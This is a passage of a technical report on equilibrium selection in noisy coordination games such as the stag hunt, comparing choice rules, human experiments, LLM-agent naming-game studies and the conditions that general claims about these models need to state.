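If people followed the logit rule, they would deviate from the best response less often when its payoff was higher, and more often when the alternative's payoff was higher. Lim and Neary tested for both effects in 12 sessions, and no session showed both. In the pooled data, deviations became rarer as the best response's payoff rose, but they did not clearly depend on the alternative's payoff. The first effect came almost entirely from one version of the game, in which 15 people preferred # and five strongly preferred &.

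In this kind of game, it is difficult to tell whether the payoff from the best response or the loss from deviating matters. For people with the same preference and the same best response, each additional person on # changes the payoffs from # and & by fixed amounts in opposite directions, so a higher payoff from the best response always comes with a larger loss from deviating. Only comparisons between the two groups, or between the two sides of a threshold, can separate the two effects.

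Mäs and Nax did find that people deviated less often when it cost them more. Their participants saw a table of each option's payoff for every possible number of others choosing it, while Lim and Neary's saw only the payoffs from meeting one other person. The table may have made the cost of a mistake easier to notice. On the other hand, Lim and Neary point out that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six payoff levels, while each of their own had 80, and that having fewer levels makes it harder to detect how deviations vary with cost.

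Hwang and colleagues ran five sessions of 200 rounds, each with two groups of ten people. In every round, each member of one group met a random member of the other. If both chose the same option, they earned that option's payoffs, and otherwise they earned nothing. One group earned more from higher-numbered options and the other from lower-numbered ones. Nobody knew what the other group earned. In each round, a person could change their choice with probability 0.9 in three sessions and 0.5 in the other two.

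With five options, we can see which way people deviate. Of 1,012 deviations, 844 were towards an option that, if both sides had agreed on it, would have paid the person at least as much as the best response. The table shows how this varied with a person's position.

| Group's preference | Best response | Deviation rate | Deviations towards a better deal | Expected if all deviations were equally likely |
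|---|---|---|---|---|
| High numbers | Option 2 | 11% | 94% | 75% |
| High numbers | Option 3 | 11% | 94% | 50% |
| High numbers | Option 4 | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| Low numbers | Option 4 | 11% | 97% | 75% |
| Low numbers | Option 3 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| Low numbers | Option 2 | 3% | 55% | 25% |

People who earned little from the current best response deviated several times as often as people who earned a lot, and almost always in their own favour. The difference in rates is consistent with logit, because when nearly everyone on the other side has settled on one option, any other choice earns almost nothing, so a person who deviates loses almost their entire payoff. Logit does not explain why people deviated in their own favour. Lim and Neary found a similar pattern. When # was the best response, people who preferred & deviated between 18% and 35% of the time, depending on the version, and people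 who preferred # deviated between 1% and 7% of the time.

A rule with this bias isn't skew-symmetric, because the odds of a choice depend on more than the payoff difference. The effect in the stag hunt depends on the size of the bias. Suppose that 101 hunters, who would all like to hunt stag, wrongly choose Stag 11% of the time when Hare is the best response and wrongly choose Hare 2% of the time when Stag is. The population still spends most of its time around all-Hare. It would spend more time around all-Stag only if the 2% rate fell below about 1.2%. The rates of 11% and 2% come from Hwang and colleagues' experiment, where the two sides wanted different outcomes, so they may not carry over to hunters who all want the same one.

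Lim and Neary also found that people who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time (46% to 56%, depending on the version), compared with 3% to 4% of the time for people who had just chosen the best response. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome. Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little clustering of deviations over time but clear differences between individuals.

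Theories that count mistakes usually assume that mistakes are independent. If the same people keep deviating for several rounds, enough people are more likely to deviate at the same time, so a group can leave an equilibrium sooner than the theory predicts.

People sometimes deviate because they misjudge payoffs, not because they are trying to change the outcome. In the experiment in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, small errors in judging payoffs accounted for roughly half of the observed noise. Such errors are also the source of mistakes under the probit rule.

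### Where groups end up

All four groups in Lim and Neary's first version started close to the split, with 8 to 11 of the 11 people who preferred # choosing it, and at most one of the 9 others. If they had never deviated, they would have stayed at the split. But two simultaneous deviations by people with the same preference are enough to leave it, compared with seven deviations to leave all-# and nine to leave all-&. Across the 12 sessions, groups crossed from the region around one equilibrium to the region around another between 5 and 27 times.

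The groups eventually converged on all-& in the first version and on all-# in the other two. The payoffs determine how many simultaneous deviations lead from the split to each of these outcomes:

| People who prefer # / & | Deviations from the split to all-# | Deviations from the split to all-& | Groups converged on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 9 | 2 | 2 | All-& |
| 12 / 8 | 2 | 4 | All-# |
| 15 / 5 | 1 | 7 | All-# |

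In the third version, rare logit mistakes would select all-&, but the groups converged on all-#, which is one deviation away from the split. In the second and third versions, the groups converged on the equilibrium that is easier to reach from the split. Rare uniform mistakes would select the outcomes the groups reached in all three versions, but 200 rounds are too few to tell whether those outcomes reflect selection or the easiest route out of the split.

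Hwang and colleagues' groups also settled on different outcomes despite facing the same payoffs. Three of the five sessions converged on one option, and the other two each converged on a different one. Hwang and colleagues conclude that they can't infer anything about long-run norms from their sessions, because such norms would take far longer to observe. In three pilot sessions, people could see the other side's payoffs, and every group settled within a few rounds on the option that paid both sides most equally. People probably brought that norm with them, so it shaped their choices before they could learn from playing.

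Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tested whether the size of the stakes affects play in a stag hunt. In all three of their games, the threshold was 80%, and Stag paid 45 against Stag and nothing against Hare. Hare paid 35 against Stag and 40 against Hare in the first game, 40 and 20 in the second, and 42 and 12 in the third. Compared with the second game, the loss from a mistake at any given population state was therefore twice as large in the first game and 0.6 times as large in the third.

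In an experiment with three games that had the same best responses but different stakes, groups of eight played in random pairs for 75 rounds. The uniform-mistakes model therefore predicts the same behaviour in all three games. Under logit, doubling all the losses from choosing the worse strategy has the same effect as halving the noise level. With higher stakes, people responded more strongly to what they had experienced, and groups settled faster and were more likely to end up on Hare, the risk-dominant strategy.

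With groups this small, 75 rounds can be long enough for a group to abandon Stag. If all eight players see what everyone chose, revise together and make uniform mistakes 5% of the time, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to take them from all-Stag to all-Hare. This happens about once in 17 rounds. Going from all-Hare to all-Stag takes seven simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 170 million rounds, so a group that starts on Hare will almost never switch to Stag. In a group as large as the 101 hunters, a session is far too short for even the switch from Stag to Hare.

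Experiments on minimum-effort games, in which a person's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, give similar results. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) found that groups above a certain size consistently ended up in the inefficient, risk-dominant equilibrium. As Lim and Neary note, the standard learning rules all predict this outcome, so it doesn't show which rule people follow.

*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* distinguishes between the rules better because it varies the cost of effort. As long as each unit of effort costs less than it can add to the payoff, the best response is to match the lowest effort among the others. Raising the cost within this range therefore doesn't change the equilibria or the best responses to what others did, but it did lower people's effort. A higher cost increases the loss from choosing too much effort and reduces the loss from choosing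 too little. A noisy version of equilibrium with a single noise parameter fitted the average effort in the final rounds.

Not all groups move towards the risk-dominant strategy. In the network experiments in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant strategy even though it was risk-dominated. Inexperienced groups adjusted step by step, and their chance of reaching that strategy didn't depend on the structure of the network. Participants' reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance. Antonioni and colleagues likewise found that clustered networks didn't reach the efficient outcome more often than random ones, although simulations had predicted they would.

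### How many committed people it takes to change a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a minority can overturn an established convention. Online groups of 20 to 30 people played a naming game, in which random pairs looked at a picture, each person typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one. The group switched when these people made up about 25% of it.

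Unlike agents in the two-strategy model, participants in this experiment could type any name, so someone who gave up the old name did not have to adopt the minority's. The minority also never revised its choice, whereas an agent who errs in the model usually returns to the best response at the next revision. The 25% is therefore not a count of mistakes like the 34 or 67 in the stag hunt.

If two names are equally good and everyone responds to the whole population, a committed minority needs half of the population to make its name the best response. A smaller share can be enough when people respond to a few recent partners. Let c be the share of committed agents, and suppose that everyone else uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a share x of a large population uses the new name, an uncommitted agent chooses it with probability 3x² − 2x³. The population settles where

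x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

When c is below 1/9, this equation has a solution in which few people use the new name, and the population can stay there. When c is above 1/9, the only solution is x = 1, so everyone ends up using the new name. The same calculation gives a tipping share of about 17% when people respond to their last five partners, 22% for nine and 24% for eleven, and the share approaches 50% as the number of remembered partners grows.

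Whether a group abandons a norm also depends on payoffs. In the experiments in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), people's preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who broke it paid a cost. A threshold model based on these benefits and costs correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them. This happened even when groups could set the cost of breaking the norm themselves, because they set it too high.

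### How language models choose

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, studied language models in a setting close to the two-strategy model. Each agent saw which of two arbitrary options every other agent supported and then chose one. Let m be the share supporting an option minus the share supporting the other. The probability that an agent chose the option followed the curve

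½[1 + tanh(βm)]

This is the logit rule for a game in which an option's payoff advantage is proportional to its lead. In a large population, the agents on average move to a majority for one option only if β is greater than 1. Otherwise they drift towards an even split. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. It was stronger in more capable models and weaker in larger groups, so every model had a group size beyond which its agents could not reach consensus. For the most capable models tested, this size was about ten times that of a typical informal human group.

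Most other studies use naming games. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, in networks where each had three neighbours and could choose from ten letters. Two connected agents played at a time, and each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two explanations of the agents' choices. Under fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter its recent partners used most, which is the best response to a small sample of past play. Under reinforcement learning, it chooses the letter that has earned it the most points. Fictitious play fitted the choices better whether the agents remembered 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

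Longer memories made agreement harder. In networks with short paths between agents, the final share of successful matches fell from 99.6% with a memory of two interactions to 85% with a memory of ten, and more letters survived. In clustered networks, neighbours matched about 90% of the time, but different parts of the network often kept different letters. With long memories, these networks settled about three times as fast as the less clustered ones, but usually on several letters. A high rate of successful matches therefore does not show that the whole population has agreed.

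Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied naming games with two words. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had already measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history of up to five interactions. Passaro and colleagues used these probabilities to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents without running a model for each choice. The games used 11 pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". For three of the four models, the population agreed fastest when everyone could meet everyone. It agreed slowest on a random network where each agent had four neighbours, which took up to 12 times as long.

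The network occasionally changed which word won. With GPT-4o, 10,000 agents who could all meet always settled on "she", while agents on the random network settled on "he" in 95% of runs. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when all could meet, but always did on the random network. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, these agents no longer agreed, so agreement on the random network depended on keeping the same neighbours.

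Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. The models often prefer one of the two words, which acts like a payoff advantage, so the table lists the preferred word and the other word separately. It gives the median across word pairs, with the committed agents placed at random among 10,000 agents.

| Model | To overturn the preferred word, all meet | To overturn the other word, all meet | To overturn the preferred word, four neighbours | To overturn the other word, four neighbours |
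|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% | 13% | 10% |

The position of the committed agents made an even larger difference. On a network where a few agents have many links, the median share was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when Passaro and colleagues placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links.

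Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran naming games with ten names among 24 agents. Ten of the 12 smaller open-weight models usually formed a convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping share for seven of them. Two of these tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%, so none fell in the 21% to 25% range that Bin Tareaf takes from Centola and colleagues' experiment. These models, like those in the other studies, are weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may choose differently.

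### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported that language models form conventions in naming games and that committed minorities can overturn them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might be reproducing experiments from their training data. When they showed a model the game's instructions and asked about them, its answers identified a coordination game, described repeating a successful choice as the best move, and predicted rapid agreement.

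In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the models treated the game as having only two players. If agents kept repeating the first name that worked, the population would stay divided, because different pairs would first succeed with different names. A memorised script also couldn't explain why committed minorities can overturn an established convention, or why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one without any committed agents.

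This shows that the agents react to their partners, but not that they work out their choices from the payoffs. A model that had learned from its training text to copy recent partners would switch conventions in the same way. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of their agents' histories to two other models, each chose the same letter as the original model about 95% of the time. We would expect this agreement if the models shared a rule, wherever they got it from.

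Bin Tareaf's experiments separate learning within the game from preferences the models already had. At first, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. In the five fastest models for which records survive, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, these models still settled on the same name, but took between 75 and 129 interactions instead of 50. Their agreement therefore came partly from a shared preference for a name and partly from responding to one another. Such preferences depend on the names and the model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked their model for a letter 2,000 times without any history and found no clear favourite.

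Presentation also affects choices in games with two options. Bin Tareaf had pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and reversed the order in which the instructions listed the two actions, without changing any words or payoffs. The cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points for the model Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of the list would make no difference under any noisy best-response rule.

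## How do results from the baseline model mislead when stated as general facts?

Most misleading statements about these models come from correct theorems or accurate reports of a simulation or an experiment, and are false because they leave out a condition that the result needs. Each of the four statements below omits at least one condition, such as the choice rule, the timing of revisions or who meets whom.

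### "Noise selects the risk-dominant strategy"

Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved this for one large population playing a symmetric game with two strategies, in the limit where mutations become rare. Young proved a similar result under similar limits. In *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, Staudigl (2012) summarizes the central result of the early papers as the claim that persistent randomness lets us select among strict equilibria, without mentioning the kind of mistakes or the number of strategies. Later in the same paragraph, Staudigl corrects this by reporting the "sober outcome" of later research, that models of this kind can't provide a robust way to choose among equilibria. One of the works cited for this is Bergin and Lipman's, in which a suitable pattern of mistakes can lead to the selection of either strategy.

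By Sandholm's theorem, the claim holds again for reasonable mistakes, but only if all agents belong to one population and meet at random in pairs. Many coordination problems instead involve two groups. In Staudigl's two-group model, each agent meets only members of the other group, and one randomly chosen agent revises at a time.

Suppose 21 buyers and 200 sellers can each use payment system A or B, and a deal goes through only if both sides use the same one. A buyer earns 9 from a deal under A and 1 under B, while a seller earns 2 under A and 3 under B. Buyers then prefer A when more than 10% of sellers use it, and sellers prefer A when more than 60% of buyers do. With two groups, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion multiplies what a buyer and a seller would each lose by switching alone. The product is 9 × 2 = 18 when everyone uses A and 1 × 3 = 3 when everyone uses B, so A is risk-dominant.

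Uniform mistakes nevertheless select B. If everyone uses A, nine buyers switching by mistake are enough to make the sellers prefer B, whereas if everyone uses B, it takes 13 to make the sellers prefer A. The buyers' strong preference for A hardly matters, because many more sellers would have to make mistakes before the buyers switched.

| Buyers / sellers | Rule | Cost of leaving all-A | Cost of leaving all-B | Selected |
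|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 / 200 | Uniform (number of mistakes) | 9 | 13 | B |
| 200 / 200 | Uniform (number of mistakes) | 81 | 21 | A |
| 21 / 200 | Logit (payoff given up) | 81 | 13 | A |

When the groups are the same size, 21 sellers can move the population away from B, and A is selected. The logit rule also selects A, even with only 21 buyers, because a buyer who leaves A by mistake loses 9, while one who leaves B loses only 1.

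The claim that "evolution" selects the risk-dominant strategy is also too general. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's evolutionary model, agents imitate, judging each strategy by a single round of random meetings, and rare mistakes select the payoff-dominant strategy instead.

Agents in the baseline model choose Hare when less than two thirds of the population plays Stag because Hare then has the higher average payoff. They are indifferent to risk, so it is misleading to say that they choose the risk-dominant strategy to avoid large losses.

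### "The selected states are those with the highest potential"

If a game has a potential and agents revise one at a time by the logit rule, the long-run probability of each arrangement of strategies among the agents is proportional to exp(potential/η), where η is the noise level. As η goes to zero, the population spends nearly all its time in the arrangement with the highest potential. One popular summary of stochastic stability leaves out these conditions, crediting Foster and Young with showing that a population converges to the states with the highest potential as experimentation dies down.

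The claim that noisy choice selects the state with the highest potential can fail in the same game if mistakes follow a different rule. In the curved stag hunt, where catching a stag takes three hunters, all-Stag has the higher potential if success pays 7. Logit mistakes select all-Stag, but uniform mistakes select all-Hare. The claim has no meaning in games without a potential, such as when one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ. If these two agents revise in random order and make uniform mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time in each of their four states, at any noise level.

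"Potential" has a second meaning in this literature. In Young's method of adding up mistakes, a convention's total is its stochastic potential. The stable conventions have the lowest total, so a reader who looked for the highest would pick the wrong state.

The theorem compares populations that each have a constant noise level, but the phrase "as experimentation dies down" suggests that noise falls while a population is moving. Suppose 101 hunters start on Stag and choose wrongly 5% of the time at first, with this rate halving after every 1,000 revisions per agent. At 5%, the average wait before they cross to Hare is about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent, so the chance that they cross in the first 1,000 is about 3 in 10¹⁵, and later periods add almost nothing to it. The population almost certainly stays on Stag forever, although all-Hare is the stochastically stable state.

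### "Spatial structure promotes cooperation"

In 1992, Nowak and May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns *b* from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero or nearly zero. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself, then copies the highest scorer among them. All players update simultaneously. Cooperators and defectors persisted together in changing patterns, and for some values of *b* the share of cooperators always settled at the same level.

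*Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, by Huberman and Glance, reports that the mathematician Sigmund cited Nowak and May's result as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among biological organisms, and suggested that random updating rules would give similar results. Huberman and Glance objected that organisms seldom have a common clock, and repeated the simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the centre. Simultaneous updating reproduced the original symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

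The scores at a border between the two strategies explain the difference. Suppose the border is straight and *b* is 1.9, which is in the range where Nowak and May found patterns that keep changing. A cooperator on the border plays six cooperators, including itself, and scores 6. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 5.7, so it copies a cooperator. If all the border defectors do so together, cooperators gain a whole row and the border stays straight.

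If only one defector switches, the cooperators behind it score 7, but the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours and score 7.6. Those defectors no longer switch, and the new cooperator copies one of them when it next updates, so cooperators can't advance one at a time. Defectors can, because a defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5. No cooperator can score more than 9, so the cooperators around it copy it.

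If *b* is 1.6, the defectors beside a lone new cooperator score only 6.4. They copy the cooperators behind it, who score 7, and the row fills with cooperators one player at a time. The defector at the corner scores 8, but cooperators who can see a neighbour scoring 9 don't copy it. Huberman and Glance's result therefore also depends on the size of the temptation to defect, and it doesn't show that cooperation on grids always requires all players to update at the same time.

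Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994, defending the benefit of spatial structure in a variety of settings. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) report that later work mostly supported the reply on timing. They also simulated 1,681 games with two strategies, using 10,000 players, several networks, several imitation rules and both kinds of updating. Timing usually made little difference. With Nowak and May's rule of copying the best neighbour, it made an important difference only in a small set of anti-coordination games, close to the game Huberman and Glance studied.

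The imitation rule mattered much more. In most of the prisoner's dilemmas, the benefit of the grid practically disappeared under every rule except copying the best neighbour. In one alternative, a player picks a neighbour at random and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in their payoffs. Hauert had concluded earlier that the benefit was almost independent of the rule. Roca and colleagues traced this partly to simulations that stopped after 48 steps, although a grid of the size used needs well over 1,000 to settle. They found the most robust benefit of spatial structure in stag hunts.

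The timing of updates can still matter in other models. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, in an anti-coordination game where each player chooses a probability of cooperating, spatial structure promotes cooperation when players update one at a time and inhibits it when they update together.

All these agents imitate, so none of this applies directly to best-response dynamics. In a prisoner's dilemma on any network, agents who choose best responses all defect once each has revised its strategy.

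Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, tested best responses in all four kinds of two-strategy game. When half the population started as cooperators, the results were practically the same on grids, random networks and networks with a few highly connected players. The timing of updates didn't matter either, provided that not everyone updated at every step. They warn against attaching "unchecked general implications" to results about cooperation. Their own conclusion is also limited, because their agents made no mistakes. When players in a Stag Hunt do make mistakes, those on a ring abandon Stag far faster than a fully mixed population does.

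### "A committed minority of 25% changes a convention"

The 25% figure comes from Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, which used only one task, one payment scheme and one way of matching people. Bin Tareaf nevertheless used it as a standard for comparing language models with humans.

In the stag hunt, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies from almost nothing to two thirds. In the table below, the committed agents never change strategy and everyone else plays a best response.

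| Who sees whom | Committed Hare players needed to overturn Stag | Committed Stag players needed to overturn Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone, no mistakes | 34% | 66% |
| Everyone sees everyone, 5% of choices wrong | 30% | 65% |
| Each agent sees two random others, no mistakes | Any share above zero | 50% |
| 101 agents on a ring, no mistakes | 1% (one agent) | 50% (51 agents, spread out) |

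Each entry follows from the threshold. For example, with full mixing and no mistakes, 34 committed Hare players leave each of the other 67 agents facing only 66 Stag players, so they all prefer Hare. On the ring, a single committed Stag player converts no one because a hunter with even one Hare neighbour prefers Hare. For the same reason, one committed Hare player converts everyone.

The second row, like the experiment, assumes that anyone can meet anyone, but its tipping share still depends on the direction of the change. Under that assumption, the tipping share is the same in both directions only if it is one half, in which case neither strategy is risk-dominant.

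### Are simple models to blame?

Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how a chameleon arises, which begins when an economist builds a "bookshelf model" whose terms seem related to the real world and whose assumptions are plausible enough that readers don't dismiss them at once. Something similar happened with Nowak and May's grid when a pattern in a simulation was treated as evidence about animals with territories.

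Pfleiderer rejects several common defences of such models, including the claims that we shouldn't judge a model by its assumptions, that all models deserve equal standing until someone runs a definitive test, and that an assumption is justified because it is standard in the literature. Uniform mistakes are a standard assumption in this field, but in several experiments people made mistakes less often when a mistake reduced their payoff more. This already gives some reason to doubt predictions that require every mistake to be equally likely.

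*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) defends simple models, including Schelling's later model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind. The board ended up sharply segregated, even when a coin needed only a third of its neighbours to be of its own kind. In Sugden's view, the model describes an imaginary city rather than a simplified real one, and readers must make an inductive leap to apply it to real cities. He thinks the leap is more reasonable when the imaginary city is a credible account of how things could have been.

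Sugden breaks the claim behind such a model into three parts: a regularity occurs in the world, certain causes operate there, and those causes produce the regularity. The model supports only the last part. In the stag hunt, the claims would be that groups abandon better conventions for safer ones, that people occasionally choose wrongly, and that wrong choices cause the change. A proof about 101 hunters gives no evidence for the first two, and it supports the third only if the change could happen within the time that real groups have.

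In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014), Gilboa, Postlewaite, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer a different defence. They argue that many models serve as cases to compare with a real problem, alongside experiments and historical examples, and not as general rules. On this view, the stag hunt is a case to compare with a real group, not a prediction of what the group will do. To judge how similar the two are, we need to know the model's conditions, including who meets whom and how agents choose.

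The four also described how economists use "analytical" models, which explore how concepts fit together without making predictions or recommendations. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, accepts that it can be worth testing whether a set of theoretical ideas is coherent, even if the model refers to nothing in the world. But he sees little or no scientific value in starting from a puzzling fact and searching for assumptions, however unrealistic, that make it consistent with standard theory. Bergin and Lipman's construction is useful in the first way. It shows only that "agents sometimes make mistakes" is too weak an assumption to support a prediction, which holds even if no real hunters make the more harmful mistake more often.

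### Does it help if many models agree?

Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see whether its result still holds. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen give the example of social scientists who check whether Schelling's segregation result depends on the rule for moving. The biologist Richard Levins defended the idea in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg helped develop the modern version, which Harris summarises as the claim that we can be more confident in a conclusion if several similar but distinct models share it.

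Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2007) argue in *Economics as robustness analysis* that much theoretical work in economics consists of deriving familiar results again from different assumptions, because economists can't tell from theory which of their idealisations are harmful. If a result still holds when they change an assumption, critics can't reject the result merely because that assumption is false.

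Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objections that a robust theorem doesn't identify a causal mechanism and that the models are rarely independent of one another. Sugden objected that robustness analysis compares models only with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that this objection takes models too literally as stand-ins for the world. They see modelling as reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a check on whether that reasoning is reliable.

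The curved stag hunt shows why a robustness check needs independent rules. When a successful hunt has a payoff of 5, the three most common rules all select Hare, and a researcher who tried only those would call the result robust. But a rule under which agents take special care to avoid large losses selects Stag. The three rules agree because none of them gives enough weight to large losses, so trying more rules like them wouldn't reveal the problem.

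A theorem about a class of rules doesn't have this weakness. When a game meets the conditions of Sandholm's theorem, every noisy best-response rule selects the same strategy, so no one needs to know which rule real agents follow. This justifies a general statement about choice rules, but not about the assumptions that Sandholm held fixed. The market with 21 buyers and 200 sellers has linear payoffs and uniform mistakes, yet its risk-dominant outcome is not selected.

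The baseline model is also useful for comparison because it is simple enough to solve exactly. When a researcher changes one assumption, any difference in the result must come from that change. For example, hunters on a ring leave Stag within a few revisions per agent. The mistake rate is the same as in the fully mixed population, so the speed must come from who sees whom.

Roca and colleagues are more pessimistic about games on spatial networks. Their results depended so strongly on details that they don't expect general laws that apply across a wide range of practical settings, and they recommend modelling each problem's game, dynamics and population closely. Their simulations include many imitation rules that respond differently to the same payoffs. Noisy best-response rules have more in common with one another, which is why a general theorem about them is possible.

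### What a claim needs to state

*A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), a survey of grid models whose cells don't all update together, notes that researchers often use such updating without mentioning it. The survey also reports an argument that modellers should match the updating scheme to the real system and describe it precisely, so that others can reproduce the results.

For the models in this report, a claim about where a population ends up should state seven things.

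| Condition | Example of a result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Game | If three hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, logit and uniform mistakes can select different strategies |
| Who meets whom | With 5% uniform mistakes, 101 hunters who mix fully take about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions each to leave Stag, but half of those on a ring have left after about five |
| Scheduling | The 101 drivers settle with 67 cables if they revise one at a time, but may switch between all and none forever if they revise together |
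| Choice rule | Best responses to a single random meeting per round differ from copying the highest earner, which can select Stag |
| Noise level | Under logit, a large population stays on Stag for a very long time at η = 0.25 and leaves within about 17 revisions per agent at η = 0.34 |
| Population size | At η = 0.25, the wait to leave Stag is about 88,000 revisions per agent for 101 hunters and more than 10³⁷ for 1,000 |
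| Time span | A population that will spend nearly all its time on Hare in the very long run can spend any realistic period on Stag |

A careless sentence such as "noise drives populations to the risk-dominant equilibrium" gives none of these. With all seven conditions, a correct version for the running example would be:

In one stag hunt, Hare always earns 2, while Stag earns 3 if the partner also plays Stag and 0 otherwise. The population has 101 agents, any two of whom are equally likely to meet. They revise their strategies one at a time in random order, and a revising agent chooses the worse strategy 5% of the time, however much payoff it loses by doing so. Over an unlimited time horizon, this population has at most 12 Stag players 99.8% of the time. But if all the agents start on Stag, the population first crosses to Hare after an average of about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent.
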